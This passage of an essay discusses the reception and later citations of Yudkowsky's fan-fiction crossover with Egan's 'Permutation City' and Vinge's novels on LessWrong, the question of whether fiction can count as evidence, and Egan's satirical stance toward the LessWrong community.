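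The crossover fits this tradition only loosely. Readers can examine Ravna's argument that there must be a bottom level and use it elsewhere, as Yudkowsky wanted. But the story is crackfic, and much of the fun of crackfic is that nobody could have predicted it. Recognising a joke about an anime series is also a different skill from working out an answer. The reader who came closest to beating a character was the one who commented about endless towers of interpreters and found a difficulty that Ravna had missed, but that reader was replying to an argument she had already made.

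*The P-Zombie Apocalypse*, on the same list of Yudkowsky's fiction, is more similar to the crossover. It is a spoof horror film about philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures physically identical to people but without experiences. Like the crossover, it has a silly premise and a joke that depends on a serious argument about minds.

The Harry Potter story began five months after the crossover and reached a far larger audience. Yudkowsky says he started it for fun while working on a non-fiction book about rationality, and was not sure anyone would be interested. By the time he wrote the description on his fiction page, it had received more than five million hits and was the most-reviewed Harry Potter fan fiction on the internet. One likely reason is that newcomers need little background. He recommends reading the first Harry Potter book or watching the first film, but says people can manage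 without either.

There is little evidence that the crossover was a rehearsal for the longer work, beyond the dates and the fact that both are fan fiction. Yudkowsky also wrote a short piece about the characters of *Haruhi Suzumiya*, a Japanese series, and commented on the same page that he should probably never do that again.

### Reception on LessWrong

In a 2026 copy of LessWrong's archive, the announcement of the crossover has 55 points, which come from readers' votes, and 107 comments. The four essays on related puzzles that Yudkowsky posted that month are a useful comparison:

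| Post, September 2009 | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| "The Lifespan Dilemma" | 81 | 223 |
| "The Anthropic Trilemma" | 79 | 235 |
| "The Finale of the Ultimate Meta Mega Crossover" | 55 | 107 |
| "Outlawing Anthropics" | 39 | 210 |
| "Forcing Anthropics" | 37 | 72 |

The story got about as many votes as the essays, though readers can vote on old posts, so the points don't show exactly what people thought in 2009. Three of the four essays drew around twice as many comments as the story's announcement. That is unsurprising, since each essay ends with a problem for readers to solve, and the announcement was only a few lines and a link.

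Some comments identified references, and others discussed the metaphysics of escape. One reader enjoyed the story and preferred its ending for *Permutation City* to Egan's own, because Yudkowsky's account of what had happened made sense to them and Egan's did not. Egan might partly sympathise, since he never managed to make the objection behind his ending precise.

The crossover is difficult for anyone who doesn't know the novels. Although its brevity was one of its selling points, the person who opened the *Spoiled Discussion of Permutation City, A Fire Upon The Deep* thread told newcomers to read two full-length novels before it, first *Permutation City* and then *A Fire Upon the Deep*.

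### Later citations

Few later writers cite the crossover. The most prominent mention is in the *Spoiled Discussion* thread. Its opening post, from 2010 or later, recommends the story for its "substantive philosophical points" but doesn't say what they are, and the comments are about other things.

Several people there found Egan's characters flat. One thought that a subplot about a man tormented by a murder he had committed could be cut without harming the book. Two others had a long argument, which didn't depend on the crossover, about whether the many-worlds interpretation is compatible with relativity. One said that if the whole universe splits into new worlds at a single instant, there must be a universal "now", which relativity rules out. The other replied that worlds are approximate patterns, like the temperature of a gas, and that nothing in the basic physics splits. The first later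 found a paper by David Wallace and Christopher Timpson describing an approach that avoids a universal "now" by giving every region of space and time its own quantum state.

*'Sci-Fi' directory*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, lists both the crossover and *Three Worlds Collide* among works from 2009, without comment. The listing is a recommendation of sorts, but Gwern doesn't use the story to make a point about simulation, ethics or computation.

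The most likely reason for the lack of citations is that *Permutation City* was published earlier and covers the ideas in more detail. According to the opening post of the *Spoiled Discussion* thread, people who have read Egan's novel struggle to discuss the metaphysics of simulation without mentioning the book. Someone who wants to explain dust theory has little reason to send people to a comic sequel that assumes they already understand it.

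### Whether a story can be evidence

Yudkowsky himself had warned against treating fiction as evidence. In a 2007 essay, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", he complained that people who heard about his work on artificial intelligence would immediately bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as though those films were past cases to learn from. A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, but a novelist has to choose one and fill in the details, and vivid details make an outcome feel likelier than it is.

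By this standard, the crossover is no evidence that we live in a simulation. Ravna's world has other levels because Yudkowsky decided it would, just as the refuge in *Permutation City* survives after Durham's program stops because Egan wrote it that way. Finding a pattern in the dust also requires knowing the whole pattern beforehand, and a commenter in the *Spoiled Discussion* thread pointed out that in the novel, the person who knows it is the author.

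An author also controls which options the characters have. The reader who preferred Yudkowsky's ending to Egan's was much less happy with "The Sword of Good", a fantasy story Yudkowsky posted the same month. Its hero has to make a prophesied choice between good and evil. The reader thought both options were bad, because one kept an oppressive monarchy and the other gave a single ruler unlimited power. They asked why a truly moral person wouldn't look for a third. Readers of the crossover can ask the same about any dilemma it presents.

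Wei Dai replied to Yudkowsky's essay in a January 2010 post called "Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight". He accepted that made-up events are not evidence, but argued that people don't have time to think of every possibility, so a story can help by showing them one they had missed. They can then judge the idea on its merits.

This is a fair description of what the crossover can do. Ravna's reasoning about a bottom level holds equally well outside the story. The commenter's reply about the tower of interpreters uses ordinary computer science, and anyone can check it without having read the story. A reader who had never thought about how someone escaping a simulation could recognise the real world would learn something, even though the characters are fictional.

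Even so, readers of fiction can accept an answer to a disputed question without noticing. In *Permutation City*, a character called Peer lives hidden inside the software of the refuge's city. One commenter in the thread pointed out that readers can follow Peer's life although the city's residents cannot detect him. Egan tells us what Peer thinks and feels, so we assume he is conscious, but whether software can be conscious is one of the main questions that dust theory raises. The crossover has the same weakness, because a simulated character who talks and worries seems as conscious as any other character in fiction. Neither work is an argument that software can be conscious.

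### Egan and LessWrong

Yudkowsky has reportedly called Egan's *Permutation City* his favourite science fiction book. Egan does not seem to return the admiration. His novel *Zendegi* (2010) includes a character called Nate Caplan, who boasts about his IQ and promotes a blog named Overpowering Falsehood, and an organisation called the Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project. LessWrong readers recognised the blog as a caricature of Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky wrote before LessWrong existed, and the organisation as a caricature of his research group, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

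One reader found this amusing because *Permutation City* and Egan's later novel *Diaspora* had probably helped inspire the institute's founders, which would make Egan partly responsible for the institute. Another reader, who had noticed little artificial intelligence in the novels, doubted this and suspected that the founders got their ideas elsewhere. Yudkowsky has said that he first encountered the idea of the singularity in a book by Vinge, which supports the second reader's view in his case.

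Egan and Vinge disagree about superintelligence, which may explain some of Egan's hostility. Another LessWrong reader said a recurring theme in Egan's fiction is that all minds face the same basic limits on computing. In this view, a bigger computer may let someone think faster and remember more, but it doesn't produce a being whose thoughts an ordinary person could never grasp. Vinge's Powers are such beings, and the institute existed because its founders expected something like them. The crossover therefore joins two authors who would disagree about what a mind could become in the TVC universe, where computing power never runs out.

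Egan returned to the subject in "Death and the Gorgon", a story in the January/February 2024 issue of *Asimov's*. *Comment on “Death and the Gorgon”*, a LessWrong review, describes it as set barely in the future. The police have an AI assistant that can do research and hold a conversation, and fake video callers can pass for real people. In Egan's 1990s novels, such gadgets were background details of much more advanced worlds, like the software mask that screens Maria Deluca's spam calls in *Permutation City*.

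The story includes a remark about the whole universe turning out to be a simulation. The reviewer thought this probably referred to Bostrom, and objected that in Bostrom's argument, our living in a simulation is only one of three possibilities.

A commenter on the review wanted to give Egan more credit, pointing out that *Permutation City* came out in 1994, four years before Tegmark's paper and seven or nine years before Bostrom's, depending on which version one counts. The dates are right, and Egan deserves credit for working out the consequences of simulated life so thoroughly and so early. But the roboticist Hans Moravec had already suggested in 1992 that future minds would replay human history so often that we are almost certainly in a replay, which is much closer to Bostrom's argument than dust theory is.

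Another reader was puzzled that Egan disliked a community he shares so many premises with. Others offered explanations of varying quality. One apparently saw signs of fanaticism in how Egan had set up his website's address, and another replied that Egan might just not know how to configure a domain name. The person who replied did agree that Egan had missed the importance of deep learning, and cited a line in the story about the AI assistant's "own statistical tables".

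Egan can consistently find simulated worlds fascinating and still mock people for building their plans around them. This is less puzzling if we don't treat his fiction as a statement of what he believes. He wrote a novel in which dust theory is true, then explained on his website why he doesn't take the theory very seriously.

Neither Egan nor Vinge, who died in 2024, is known to have commented on the crossover.
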